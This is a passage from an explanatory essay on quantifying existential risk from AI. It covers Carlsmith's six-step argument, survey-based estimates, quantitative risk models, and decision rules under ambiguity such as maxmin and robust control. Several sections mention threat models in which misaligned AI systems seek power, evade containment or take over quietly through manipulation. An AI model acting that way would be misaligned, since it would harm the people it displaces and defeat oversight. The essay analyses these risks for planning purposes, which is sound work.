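2. There are strong incentives to build them.
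3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do a lot of damage.
5. They end up permanently disempowering almost all of humanity.
6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The catastrophe happens only if all six steps do, so Carlsmith gave each step a probability, given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them. Six steps at 60% each would come to 4.7%. Carlsmith first estimated about 5% and later raised this to about 10%.

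Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities for its six steps. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project then turned the argument into an interactive model that anyone could run in a web browser. Multiplying each reviewer's probabilities together gave a median risk of 9.15%, but the results varied very widely. A few reviewers had no result because they were reluctant to accept the six steps.

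The MTAIR researchers thought no single average of such different opinions would be credible, so they also modelled the disagreement. For each of the six steps, they treated the reviewers' answers as a sample from a larger population of experts and fitted a probability distribution to them. They then drew one value from each distribution, multiplied the six values, and repeated this many times. Each result represents what one imaginary expert might conclude. About 10% of these experts put the risk above 17%, and about 5% put it above 27%.

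Users could also weigh this detailed model against "outside-view" arguments, which judge a forecast by the record of similar ones. One such argument is that past predictions of human extinction have been wrong. An opposing one is that humans displaced many other species because they were more intelligent, and AI might do the same to humans. Users gave each kind of argument a credence and a weight. For example, if the detailed model gives 9% and the outside view 1%, the weighted average is 7% with weights of 3 to 1 and 5% with equal weights. The project treated the outside view partly as a correction for unknown flaws in the detailed model. Participants in a later workshop preferred equal weights, which gave the outside view more influence than the default setting did.

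The same participants found problems that no weighting of the reviewers' estimates could fix. They discussed several kinds of takeover, including a quiet one through manipulation and economic pressure. That kind fits the model poorly, because the model includes a trillion dollars of damage as a stage on the way to takeover. All the reviewers' estimates used the same six steps, so averaging them addressed uncertainty about the model's parameters but not about its structure.

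### Why more doubt can seem to lower the risk

When the MTAIR researchers started from Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate and added more and more uncertainty to each step, the median estimate fell to about 0.75%. It is odd that greater uncertainty about the steps should lower the estimated risk.

To see the effect in a simpler case, suppose an analyst gives each of six steps a 50% chance, so that the product is 1.6%. Now suppose she is unsure of these figures, and thinks each could equally well be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The means are still 50% for each step and 1.6% for the product. But in the median case, three steps are at 10% and three at 90%, and the product is only 0.07%. A single step at 10% keeps the product below 10%, however high the other figures are. The mean stays at 1.6% because in a few cases most or all of the steps are at 90%, and the product can then be as high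 as 53%.

For a planner who minimises expected harm, the mean is what matters, and in the interactive model it hardly changed as the uncertainty grew. The fall in the median also depends on how the analyst frames the problem. If survival needs six things to go right, and each has a 10% or a 90% chance, the median chance of survival is 0.07%, so the same uncertainty makes doom look almost certain.

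The mean does change if the doubts are connected. For two uncertain quantities x and y, the rule is:

E(xy) = E(x) × E(y) + cov(x, y)

E stands for the mean, and the covariance, cov(x, y), is positive if x and y tend to be high together. Suppose the analyst has two advisers and thinks each is equally likely to be right. The optimist puts every step at 10%, and the pessimist puts every step at 90%. The product of the steps' probabilities is 0.0001% for the optimist and 53% for the pessimist, so the mean is 27%, which is 17 times the figure if her doubts about the steps were independent.

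*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) treats the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues as layers of protection. It argues that someone with no idea how strong each layer is should give doom a higher probability than it first seems, because the layers may be strong or weak together. If each of the four layers independently has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of doom is 6.25%. If the layers are instead equally likely to be all strong, each with a 10% chance of failing, or all weak, each with a 90% chance, the probability is 33%.

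Correlation matters greatly for a well-known argument that the risk from AI is lower than most people concerned about it think. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI, using steps like Carlsmith's but assuming that human-level AI arrives. Bates then built 5,000 artificial estimates, choosing a respondent at random for each step and using that person's figure. The headline figure was 1.6%. About half of the estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more.

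That figure is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low estimates a lot of influence. For example, the ordinary mean of 50% and 0.01% is 25%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 1%. This method has done well in some tests of combining people's forecasts of the same event, but Bates applied it to artificial mixtures of opinions. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 estimates was 9.6%.

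Mixing the answers also broke any link between them. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think that a misaligned system would be hard to stop, and random mixing treats these opinions as unrelated. In reply to this objection, Bates kept each respondent's answers together and got an ordinary mean of about 17%, though gaps in the survey data make the comparison inexact. The drop from 17% to 1.6% therefore comes from both the mixing and the type of average, and neither choice is right for a planner who wants the expected harm.

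Bates took the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who had used it on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy that seems to have room for many. The effect is real in that case because they asked how likely it is that humanity is alone, and greater uncertainty about the average number of civilisations can make zero much more likely even if the mean number stays high. With AI, the question is how likely a single catastrophe is, and the answer is a mean.

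The spread of Bates's results is still useful, because if the world is probably either quite safe or very dangerous, finding out which could be very valuable. Bates recommends spending much more on finding out. The survey suggests looking at whether people could contain a misaligned system, the question on which experts and non-experts differed most. Experts put the chance that people could not at about three in four, and non-experts put it at about one in two.

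### Quantitative risk models since 2025

More recent work estimates the steps from data where possible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six stages: define the scenarios, break each into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators such as test scores, estimate how much risk AI adds at each level of the indicator, and combine the results. In the researchers' cybersecurity models, the parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success, and the damage from a successful attack.

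In an invented example, 100 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raises attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 3%, the total rises to $45 million. Because data are scarce, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and an interval for each of these quantities. They fit distributions to the answers and run a simulation to get a range of yearly damage, which they can use to estimate the chance that losses exceed a given amount. They also use large language models as extra "experts", because few people know both AI and the field in question.

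Murray and colleagues designed the method for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up through many knock-on effects, such as labour market disruption. Concentration of power (C) may often be such a harm, so a ranking based only on risks that fit the method could leave C out without anyone deciding it was unimportant.

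In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) prefer Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. Evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. In a network for phishing, arrows might run from AI models' ability to message quality and the number of targets, and from those to the number of victims. Phishing filters can be another variable.

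Some data exist for both sides of such a network. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in a fully automated phishing email, about the same as for emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues propose counting an expert's opinion as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert expects a 20% success rate and is confident enough for this to count as 2 successes in 10 attempts. If 20 of 40 real attempts then succeed, the estimate becomes (2 + 20) ÷ 50, or 44%.

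Networks have limits that matter for AI. Their tables grow quickly. A variable with ten arrows pointing to it, each from a variable with two states, needs a table with 1,024 rows. The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, so the network can't directly represent the feedback between AI systems and AI research. An analyst can get round this by copying the variables for each year and drawing arrows from one year to the next, but this makes the tables even larger.

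In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. They are more cautious about precision, and ask assessors for broad probability bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Assessors also record the assumptions behind each estimate. This avoids false precision, but the bands can't be used to rank scenarios that fall within the same one. For example, a band from 1% to 10% would contain all three scenarios in the running example, which have probabilities of 4.8%, 3.8% and 2.8% at p = 0.8.

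### Does it matter if models agree on the order?

Later in 2026, the workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches, drawing on a meeting of 22 experts. The experts increasingly agreed that the field needs several risk models and should not look for a single best one. Different questions may need different models. A regulator who wants to know whether a risk has crossed a limit needs a model that is accurate near that limit, while one choosing between safety measures needs a model that gets causes and effects right. Using several models also shows which assumptions affect the results.

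Their paper adds that whether models agree on the ranking of interventions may matter more than the accuracy of any estimate. Two models might disagree widely about the yearly damage and still agree that one safety measure is better than another. Such agreement is valuable because if action x leaves less harm than action y under every model, then x has the lower expected harm however the models are weighted.

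In the running example, misuse (A) is more likely than concentration of power (C) under both M1 and M2, so ordering those two doesn't require p. But the position of loss of control (B) depends on the model, and the ranking of actions differs even more. From best to worst, the order is a, r, b under M1 and b, r, a under M2. The only result common to both action rankings is that each action is better than none. A planner who can take only one action therefore still needs p to choose it, which is the most important choice in this example.

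Agreement between models can also be misleading. M1 and M2 both put A one percentage point ahead of C, but only because both omit the case of rapid progress with obedient systems. If a third model, M3, covers that case and gives C a 10% probability but leaves A at 4%, C overtakes A once M3 has a weight above one in seven.

Even when models correctly agree on which action leaves less risk, that action may be the worse choice if it affects which model comes true. For example, a defence programme might leave a risk of 6% under M1 and 19% under M2, lower than action r under both. If the programme also speeds up AI research and so reduces p, the probability of M1, from 0.8 to 0.7, its expected risk is 9.9%, compared with 9.1% for r.

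In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independent inputs, which they think is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If four factors in a risk model are each equally likely to stay the same or double, the expected risk is multiplied by about 5 when they are independent and by 8.5 when they move together. An analyst who models these links for one scenario but not another could therefore change how the two rank without learning anything new about either.

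The other problem is that risk models include only some of the ways a harm can happen, so many of their estimates are lower bounds. There is a detailed public catalogue of attackers' methods for cybersecurity, but nothing similar for loss of control. Suppose the true risks are 4% for cyberattacks and 8% for loss of control. If the models capture 80% of the first and 20% of the second, the estimates will be 3.2% and 1.6%, and cyberattacks will wrongly rank above loss of control.

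### Where the weights come from

Weather forecasters can avoid a common criticism of model averaging, that the weights are arbitrary. The workshop paper cites their use of Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it has predicted the weather. Forecasters get a new result every day, and the averaged forecasts have been well calibrated. World models of AI can be scored on how well they predict the pace of AI progress, but not on catastrophes that have not happened, and success at predicting progress is weak evidence that a model is right about control.

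The ranking can also depend on how analysts count models. Suppose a team has nine versions of M1, with slightly different growth rates, and one version of M2. If every version gets an equal weight, M2 gets 10%, and misuse comes first. If the team first divides the weight equally between gradual and rapid progress, M2 gets 50%, and loss of control is three times as likely as misuse, even though the evidence is the same. It is more sensible to weight the main assumptions first and then divide each weight among the versions, but people can disagree about which assumptions are the main ones.

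A Bayesian can answer that a planner seldom needs exact weights. In the example, she only has to decide whether p is above or below 0.82. A wrong choice adds little expected risk if p is close to 0.82, and more if p is far from it. If she chooses b when p should have been 0.85, her expected risk is less than 0.2 points higher than with r. If she relies on M1 and chooses a when p should have been 0.5, she accepts 3.5 points of extra risk.

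The objection that the right model may be missing is harder to answer. Bayes' rule moves weight towards whichever listed model predicts best, even if all of them predict badly. Suppose M1 gives a repeated event a 20% chance each time and M2 gives it 90%, but the true figure is 50%. If the event occurs in 10 of 20 trials, the evidence favours M1 by about 315 to 1. Someone who began with equal weights would then be 99.7% sure of M1, even though its figure is wrong by 30 percentage points.

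The analyst can partly remedy this by testing each model against the data as well as against its rivals. If M1 were right, the probability of 10 or more occurrences in 20 trials would be about 0.3%, so a result like that should lead her to look for another model. She can also reserve some weight for models that nobody has described, but then she has to guess what would happen under them. Neither remedy helps much with a catastrophe that can happen only once. In that case the planner has to test the model's earlier steps, such as how much AI helps attackers, and hope that the later ones are sound.

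### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject the use of probability estimates in public decisions about existential risk. They argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

A forecaster can use past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, similarly argues that a trend in deaths from AI so far would describe today's technology, not the future systems that people fear. A forecaster can also reason from a theory, as physicists do when they extrapolate from the many small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal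 judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

A good track record would not show that a forecaster's estimates for rare events are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never reports less than 1%. Telling from a standard score that the other is better would take around 100 million forecasts. Common scoring rules also penalize giving a rare event too low a probability far more than giving it too high a one, which may encourage high estimates. And no model can give the probability that it is itself wrong, so the last step in combining models is always a guess.

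This is a strong argument against treating a figure such as 3% as a measurement, but a weaker one against averaging in general. The example with 100 million forecasts concerns probabilities below 1%. By the same formula, a forecaster who never gave a probability below 20% would stand out after hundreds or thousands of forecasts, though skill at other questions might not carry over to AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, which can provide some of the evidence for choosing between M1 and M2.

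In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that probabilities let people see who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they complement scenario planning. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has a stake in the answer. Murray and colleagues make a similar argument for their risk models. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and no rise occurs, the model clearly needs revision, while a prediction of "significant" damage is much harder to refute. Both arguments are stronger for frequent harms than for extinction.

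The deeper disagreement is about what a government should do without a reliable risk estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This rule excludes a policy that does net harm under a low-risk model, however much good it would do under another. Suppose action b has side effects as bad as one percentage point of risk. Under M1 it prevents half a point of risk, so it does more harm than good. Under M2 it prevents ten points. At p = 0.8 its expected net benefit is 1.4 points, yet their rule would exclude it. One reader of their essay raised a similar objection, arguing that uncertainty applies in both directions and that policies should also do well if the risk is high.

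Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two mistakes differently because they think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, those who want restrictions therefore carry the burden of proof. Someone who thinks a government's first duty is to protect its citizens from disaster might put the burden on those who oppose restrictions.

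This dispute matters most when reasonable people's weights favor different actions. If everyone's value of p is between 0.5 and 0.8, they can disagree about the exact number and still agree on b. If the values run from 0.75 to 0.95, each of the three actions is best for somebody, and averaging gives the planner no way to choose whose weights to use.

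## Decision rules for when the probabilities of models are unknown

A planner whose advisers give values of p from 0.75 to 0.95 may decline to pick one. Strict Bayesians would call that a mistake, because they think a rational person's choices always fit a single set of probabilities. The best-known challenge to this view is the Ellsberg paradox, a thought experiment from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961).

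### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if it matches her bet. She first chooses between betting on red and betting on black, and most people choose red. She then chooses between betting on "black or yellow" and betting on "red or yellow", and most people choose "black or yellow".

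Each choice seems sensible, but no single set of probabilities fits both:

1. If the player prefers red to black, she must think red more likely, so P(red) > P(black).
2. If she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).
3. Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first step.

Her attitude to money can't explain the contradiction, because every bet has the same two prizes. The usual explanation is that she prefers known chances, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, and a bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3. The chance for black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance for "red or yellow" anything from 1/3 to 1. Ellsberg considered this behaviour deliberate and orderly. In his view, people who choose this way act as if bad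 outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, but they don't expect the worst.

Experiments have mostly confirmed his guess about what people choose. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013), a review of the field, covers experiments on students, business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. But people show much less ambiguity aversion when they price each bet separately than when they compare two bets directly. They may also prefer the unknown urn when the known chance of winning is small, because the unknown chance could be higher.

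People tend to dislike ambiguity about a small chance of harm, and to mind it less as the harm becomes more likely. One study put the turning point at a probability of about one half. The scenarios in the running example all have probabilities of 20% or less, so most people would probably dislike ambiguity about them.

### Judging each action by its worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that fits Ellsberg's choices. They suggest that the player has too little information to settle on one set of probabilities, so she considers many. She calculates a bet's expected utility under each set and judges the bet by the lowest. If she allows any mixture of black and yellow, the bet on red is worth 1/3 of the prize and the bet on black is worth nothing, since there might be no black balls. "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red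 or yellow" is worth 1/3, since there might be no yellow balls. She therefore makes both of the common choices.

The planner wants to minimise harm, so for her the rule is to choose the action with the lowest worst-case risk. Write H(x, p) for the expected risk left after action x when M1, the model of gradual progress and mostly obedient systems, has probability p. If she accepts any p from 0.70 to 0.95, she judges x by:

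W(x) = the highest value of H(x, p) for p between 0.70 and 0.95

| Action | Expected risk at p = 0.70 | Expected risk at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| a: halves A (misuse) | 11.25% | 6.88% |
| b: halves B (loss of control) | 9.75% | 7.88% |
| r: cuts every scenario by a fifth | 10.48% | 7.08% |

Every action leaves more risk under M2, the model of rapid progress and weak control, so the worst case for each is p = 0.70. The planner therefore chooses b, whose worst case is 9.75%.

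For these three actions, the rule gives the same answer as ordinary averaging with p = 0.70. It gives a different answer when actions have their worst cases at opposite ends of the range. Suppose the planner can also impose a moratorium on AI research, which leaves the equivalent of a 12% risk under M1 and 4% under M2, counting the benefits that people would lose. At p = 0.70 the moratorium is slightly better than b, with 9.6% against 9.75%. The planner still chooses b, because she in effect judges b at p = 0.70 and the moratorium at its own worst case, p = 0.95, where it leaves 11.6%.

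In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a harsher rule, which compares actions by how each does under its worst model and uses no probabilities for the models. In the running example, M2 is the worst model for every action, and b is again the best choice at 15%, compared with 20% for r and 23.5% for a. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule becomes Wald's if the planner lets p range from 0 to 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler justified their rule by proving that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions must choose as if following it. They kept most of the conditions behind expected utility and replaced a strong one with two that are easier to satisfy. One is that combining two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, never changes which option is better. The other is that when two options are equally good, a lottery between them is at least as good as either. The lottery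 can be better because it hedges. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have no chance of winning in the worst case, but a player who tosses a coin to choose between them wins with probability 1/3 however many of the balls are black. Under expected utility, the coin toss could never be better than both bets.

### Mixing the worst case with the best

A planner who looks only at the worst case would reject an action that was slightly worse at p = 0.70 and far better at every other value. A milder rule gives some weight to the best case too. If α is the weight on the worst case, she minimises:

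α × (highest expected risk) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected risk)

With α = 0.5, this gives 9.06% for a, 8.81% for b and 8.78% for r, so r is narrowly the best. Action a is best when α is below about 0.21, r between there and about 0.52, and b above that. The rule is the same as the worst-case rule at α = 1 and uses only the best case at α = 0.

α may not be a reliable measure of caution, because Machina and Siniscalchi show that choices alone may not reveal it. In the urn, someone who puts a weight of 2/3 on the worst case and allows any mixture of black and yellow makes the same choices as someone who looks only at the worst case but is sure that at least 20 of the 90 balls are black. Similarly, with α = 0.6 and a range from 0.70 to 0.95, the planner ranks a, b and r exactly as a worst-case planner would with a range from 0.80 to 0.95, so an observer couldn't tell whether she was less cautious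 or better informed.

In Ellsberg's own proposal, a person weights her best estimate by her confidence in it and gives the remaining weight to the worst case among the probabilities she can't rule out. Suppose the planner's best estimate is p = 0.88, for which r has the lowest expected risk. If her confidence in that estimate is less than about two-thirds, and she gives the remaining weight to p = 0.70, she chooses b.

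### The smooth rule

The rules so far use only a few points in the range, however plausible the others are. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that takes account of every model and its probability. The decision maker first calculates the expected utility of an action under each model. She then transforms each result with a function φ and averages the transformed values, weighted by the models' probabilities:

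value of x = P(M1) × φ(expected utility of x under M1) + P(M2) × φ(expected utility of x under M2)

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ bends so that each further gain counts for less, a bad result under one model outweighs an equally large improvement under another, and the decision maker is averse to ambiguity. For the planner, a simple way to get this effect is to square the risk left under each model, average the squares and choose the lowest:

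S(x) = p × H(x | M1)² + (1 − p) × H(x | M2)²

With risks in percentage points, the averages are:

| p | a | b | r | Choice under the smooth rule | Choice under plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 61.8 | 64.7 | 58.9 | r | a |
| 0.85 | 113.4 | 81.6 | 94.8 | b | r |

At p = 0.95, action a leaves slightly less risk on average than r. But if M2 is right, a leaves 23.5% and r leaves 20%. The squares of these are 552 and 400, a difference large enough to put r ahead even though M2 has a weight of only 5%. Squaring raises both thresholds. The planner now chooses a only when p is above about 0.97, and b whenever p is below about 0.92, compared with 0.90 and 0.82 under plain averaging.

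The choice of the square was arbitrary. A cube or higher power would make her more cautious, and as the power rises without limit, she ends up considering only M2, as Wald's rule requires. In this sense, the worst-case rule is the smooth rule with infinite ambiguity aversion.

For Klibanoff and colleagues, the main advantage of their rule is that it separates beliefs from attitudes. The planner's p represents what she believes about the models, and φ represents how much she dislikes not knowing which is right. They imagine a manager who thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. The manager may consider this guess much less solid than a 20% chance in a lottery and want to be more careful when relying on it, and the shape of φ represents that extra care.

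In principle, an analyst could find someone's φ by offering them bets on which model is right and comparing their choices with those they make at known odds. If the models describe an urn, the experimenter can settle the bets by counting the balls. Machina and Siniscalchi warn that in other settings nobody may be able to observe which model is right. This is often true of world models of AI, since a period without a disaster would be likely under both M1 and M2.

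The smooth rule also needs a value of p, so it doesn't help a planner who refuses to give probabilities. It suits one who can give them but wants to be careful with them.

### Doubting the models themselves

Control engineers have long faced a related problem, because their equations describe a machine only approximately. They look for controls that still work when the equations are somewhat wrong. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted this approach, known as robust control, to economic decisions. Their decision maker has one reference model, which she considers a good approximation, and wants to guard against the possibility that the true distribution is a different one close to it.

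It helps to imagine an opponent who can replace the reference probabilities with worse ones but must pay for the change. If the planner's reference is p, the opponent picks a different value, p′, to maximise:

H(x, p′) − λ × R(p′, p)

The planner then chooses the action for which this maximum is lowest. R is the relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In this two-model case it is:

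R(p′, p) = p′ × ln(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) × ln((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

R is zero when p′ equals p and grows as they move apart. The opponent incurs a small penalty for changes that would be hard to detect in data and a large one for obvious changes. The number λ scales this penalty. It is high when the planner trusts her reference and low when she fears it is badly wrong.

Suppose the reference is p = 0.95 and λ is 10 percentage points. Against action a, the opponent lowers p to about 0.77, because a leaves so much risk under M2. Against b, which is less exposed to M2, it is only worth lowering p to 0.90. The table gives the resulting scores, in percentage points:

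| λ | a | b | r | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.08 | 7.91 | 7.20 | a |
| 10 | 8.13 | 8.04 | 7.75 | r |
| 5 | 10.79 | 8.30 | 9.08 | b |

The choice changes from a to r when λ falls below about 20, and from r to b when it falls below about 7.5. A smooth rule with an exponential φ gives the same scores, so one calculation can represent either doubt about a reference model or dislike of ambiguity between M1 and M2.

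Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues separate the two kinds of doubt. They start with several "structured" models, which have some scientific or practical justification, and suppose that the decision maker fears none of them is right. She therefore also considers "unstructured" models, which are distributions with no theory behind them that show how the structured ones might fail. The penalty now depends on the distance from an unstructured model to the nearest structured one. If the structured set is every p from 0.70 to 0.95, the opponent maximises:

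H(x, p′) − λ × (the smallest R(p′, q) for any q between 0.70 and 0.95)

Values within the range carry no penalty, and the penalty for values outside it grows with distance. With λ = 10, the scores are 14.9 for a, 10.4 for b and 12.7 for r. The planner chooses b, as she did under the worst-case rule, but b's score has risen from 9.75 because the opponent can now push p below 0.70. A planner whose λ is infinite is back to the worst-case rule, so even if she knows that all her models are wrong, this doesn't affect her choice.

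Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also give conditions on preferences from which their rule follows. One part of their argument starts from a stricter comparison, in which one option is better than another only if it is better whichever structured model is used to compare them. This leaves many pairs of options unranked, and the rule is a cautious way to rank them.

This method covers only errors in the probabilities of things the structured models consider possible, because relative entropy puts an infinite penalty on any distribution that gives a positive probability to anything else. The calculation above includes only M1 and M2, so the opponent can change their weights but can't introduce M3, the case of rapid progress with obedient systems. A finer grid, with a column for each disaster, would let the opponent raise the probability of concentrated power (C) to the 10% that M3 implies, but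 the grid still couldn't represent a kind of disaster that nobody had listed. Most decision rules for deep uncertainty share this limit, as Helgeson notes, because they start from a finished grid of actions and states.

### How people react to each kind of doubt

Aydogan and colleagues used decks of cards to test whether people separate doubt about which listed model is right from doubt about the whole list. For each bet, students made 12 choices between the bet and a sure sum, which ranged from €0 to €20. The sum at which a student switched from the bet to the money showed what the bet was worth to that student. To create doubt about the list, the researchers told students that at least half of the decks in a pile were of two stated types and that the rest might be different. A colleague who was not in the room had prepared the decks, so nobody present knew more about them than the students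 did.

About 20% of the students treated all the bets alike, as ordinary averaging implies. Another 31% reacted to unknown chances but not to a two-step lottery with known odds at each step. The largest group, 41%, reacted to both, and the remaining 8% reacted only to the two-step lottery.

Judging by the last two groups, some students may have disliked complicated bets more than unknown probabilities. An experiment with 84 professionals at an actuaries' conference is evidence against this being the main explanation. The prize was €200, although only one participant in ten received a payment. Only 17% of the actuaries reacted to the two steps, compared with 49% of the students. But the actuaries would give up 13.1% of the expected payoff to avoid both unknown odds and a possibly incomplete list, a share comparable to the students'.

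Another explanation is that people dislike an ambiguous bet only when they see it beside a clearer one. To test this, Aydogan and colleagues ran an online experiment that assigned each of 740 students to a single type of two-step bet. The average premium for avoiding both doubts was still 11.2%. All three experiments used modest prizes and no losses, so they are weak evidence of how people would want a government to treat a small chance of catastrophe.

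### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

The economist Howard Raiffa raised an early objection to Ellsberg's choices. A player who prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", should also prefer a coin toss between her two favourites to a coin toss between the two bets she rejected. But whichever ball comes out, each coin toss gives her exactly a 50% chance of $100. Raiffa concluded that "something must give". A defender of Ellsberg's choices can answer that the two rejected bets are ambiguous in opposite directions, so a coin toss between them acts as a hedge, removing the ambiguity that made each unattractive.

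In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) make a broader case by looking at choices over time. They use a test of rationality that Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested, in which a choice fails if people would regret it after hearing it explained, without learning anything new about the facts. They argue that Ellsberg's choices fail this test once the player can learn something along the way.

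Suppose the player will hear whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins. If not, she must then bet on red or black. Beforehand, she prefers the plan of betting on black, which amounts to a bet on "black or yellow". When she hears that the ball is not yellow, she updates every mixture she considers possible and finds that the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so she abandons her plan and bets on red, which amounts to the bet she had ranked lower, "red or yellow".

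If she doesn't foresee the change, she might pay a small fee to enter this game and end up with a bet she could have had without the fee. If she does foresee it, she would rather not hear whether the ball is yellow, because not hearing lets her keep "black or yellow", which has a worst-case value of about $67 instead of $33. She would therefore pay up to $33 to avoid free information, which is awkward for a theory about people who lack information.

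She could also force herself to keep to her plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that sunk costs would then affect her choices. Suppose she can pay in advance for a prize if the ball is yellow, and will later choose between red and black if it is not. Her best plan is to choose black if she pays and red if she doesn't. When she hears that the ball is not yellow, her choice therefore depends on whether she has spent money she can't get back, although her information and the remaining prizes are the same in both cases.

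To remove the inconsistency, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that the player update her beliefs in whatever way keeps her original plan optimal. In the urn example, she would drop from consideration every mixture with fewer than 15 black balls. The chance of black, given that the ball is not yellow, would then be at least 1/3, so she would no longer have a reason to switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her beliefs after the same news would depend on what she had planned.

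Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that the worst-case rule is consistent over time if the set of probabilities has a structure suited to a fixed order in which information arrives. For the urn, that structure would require the decision maker to consider values other than 1/3 for the probability of red, although she knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red.

A planner can also accept the inconsistency and plan around it. A smoker who wants to quit may throw away the cigarettes so as not to give in later, and nobody calls that irrational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that a craving for nicotine is a physical fact, whereas a person can change how they think about uncertainty after noticing the problem. This assumes that a better way of thinking is available. Bayesians recommend using a single probability, but their theory doesn't determine which one. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and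 Weinstein themselves credit the pioneers of ambiguity theory with exposing the failure of Bayesian methods to explain what makes beliefs reasonable. A planner who picks p = 0.88 without good grounds will make consistent decisions, but they may all rest on the wrong probability.

The inconsistency can't affect a choice among a, b and r, because all three have their worst case at the low end of the range of p. A worst-case planner choosing among them acts as a Bayesian with p = 0.70 would, before and after any evidence, so she has no reason to refuse a free study. The inconsistency can arise when she adds the moratorium, which has its worst case at the high end. A planner can therefore check, before using the rule, whether the actions have their worst cases at different values of p.

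Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people avoid bets with unknown odds in Ellsberg's experiment out of a habit that usually serves them well. In everyday life, someone who offers such a bet may have arranged the odds to win, so caution is sensible. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider the habit a mistake in the experiment, where nobody is trying to beat the player. By this standard, extra caution could be rational for some AI risks, because attackers choose targets where defences are weak, and a developer might report only the evidence that makes its AI systems look controllable. But no opponent decides whether AI progress will be gradual, so on their view a planner should not be extra cautious about that question merely because the probability is unknown.

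### Who sets the range?

These calculations depend heavily on the range from 0.70 to 0.95, and none of the rules provides a way to choose it. Under the worst-case rule, only the lower end matters for a, b and r, so raising the upper end from 0.95 to 0.99 changes nothing. The planner makes the same choice as under plain averaging at the lower end, so the thresholds are again 0.82 and 0.90.

One adviser can therefore decide the outcome. Suppose 19 of 20 advisers give values between 0.85 and 0.95, averaging 0.90, and the other gives 0.60. The planner chooses b if she uses the full range, but r if she first removes the highest and lowest values, as some panels do. She also chooses r if she uses the equally weighted average of all 20, which is 0.885, and she would still do so if the dissenter said 0.30. If advocates know that she uses the worst-case rule, an advocate of b needs only one low estimate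 that she can't dismiss, while an advocate of a has to discredit every estimate below 0.90. If the moratorium is also an option, the highest estimate matters too, and the moratorium's opponents gain a reason to argue for a high one.

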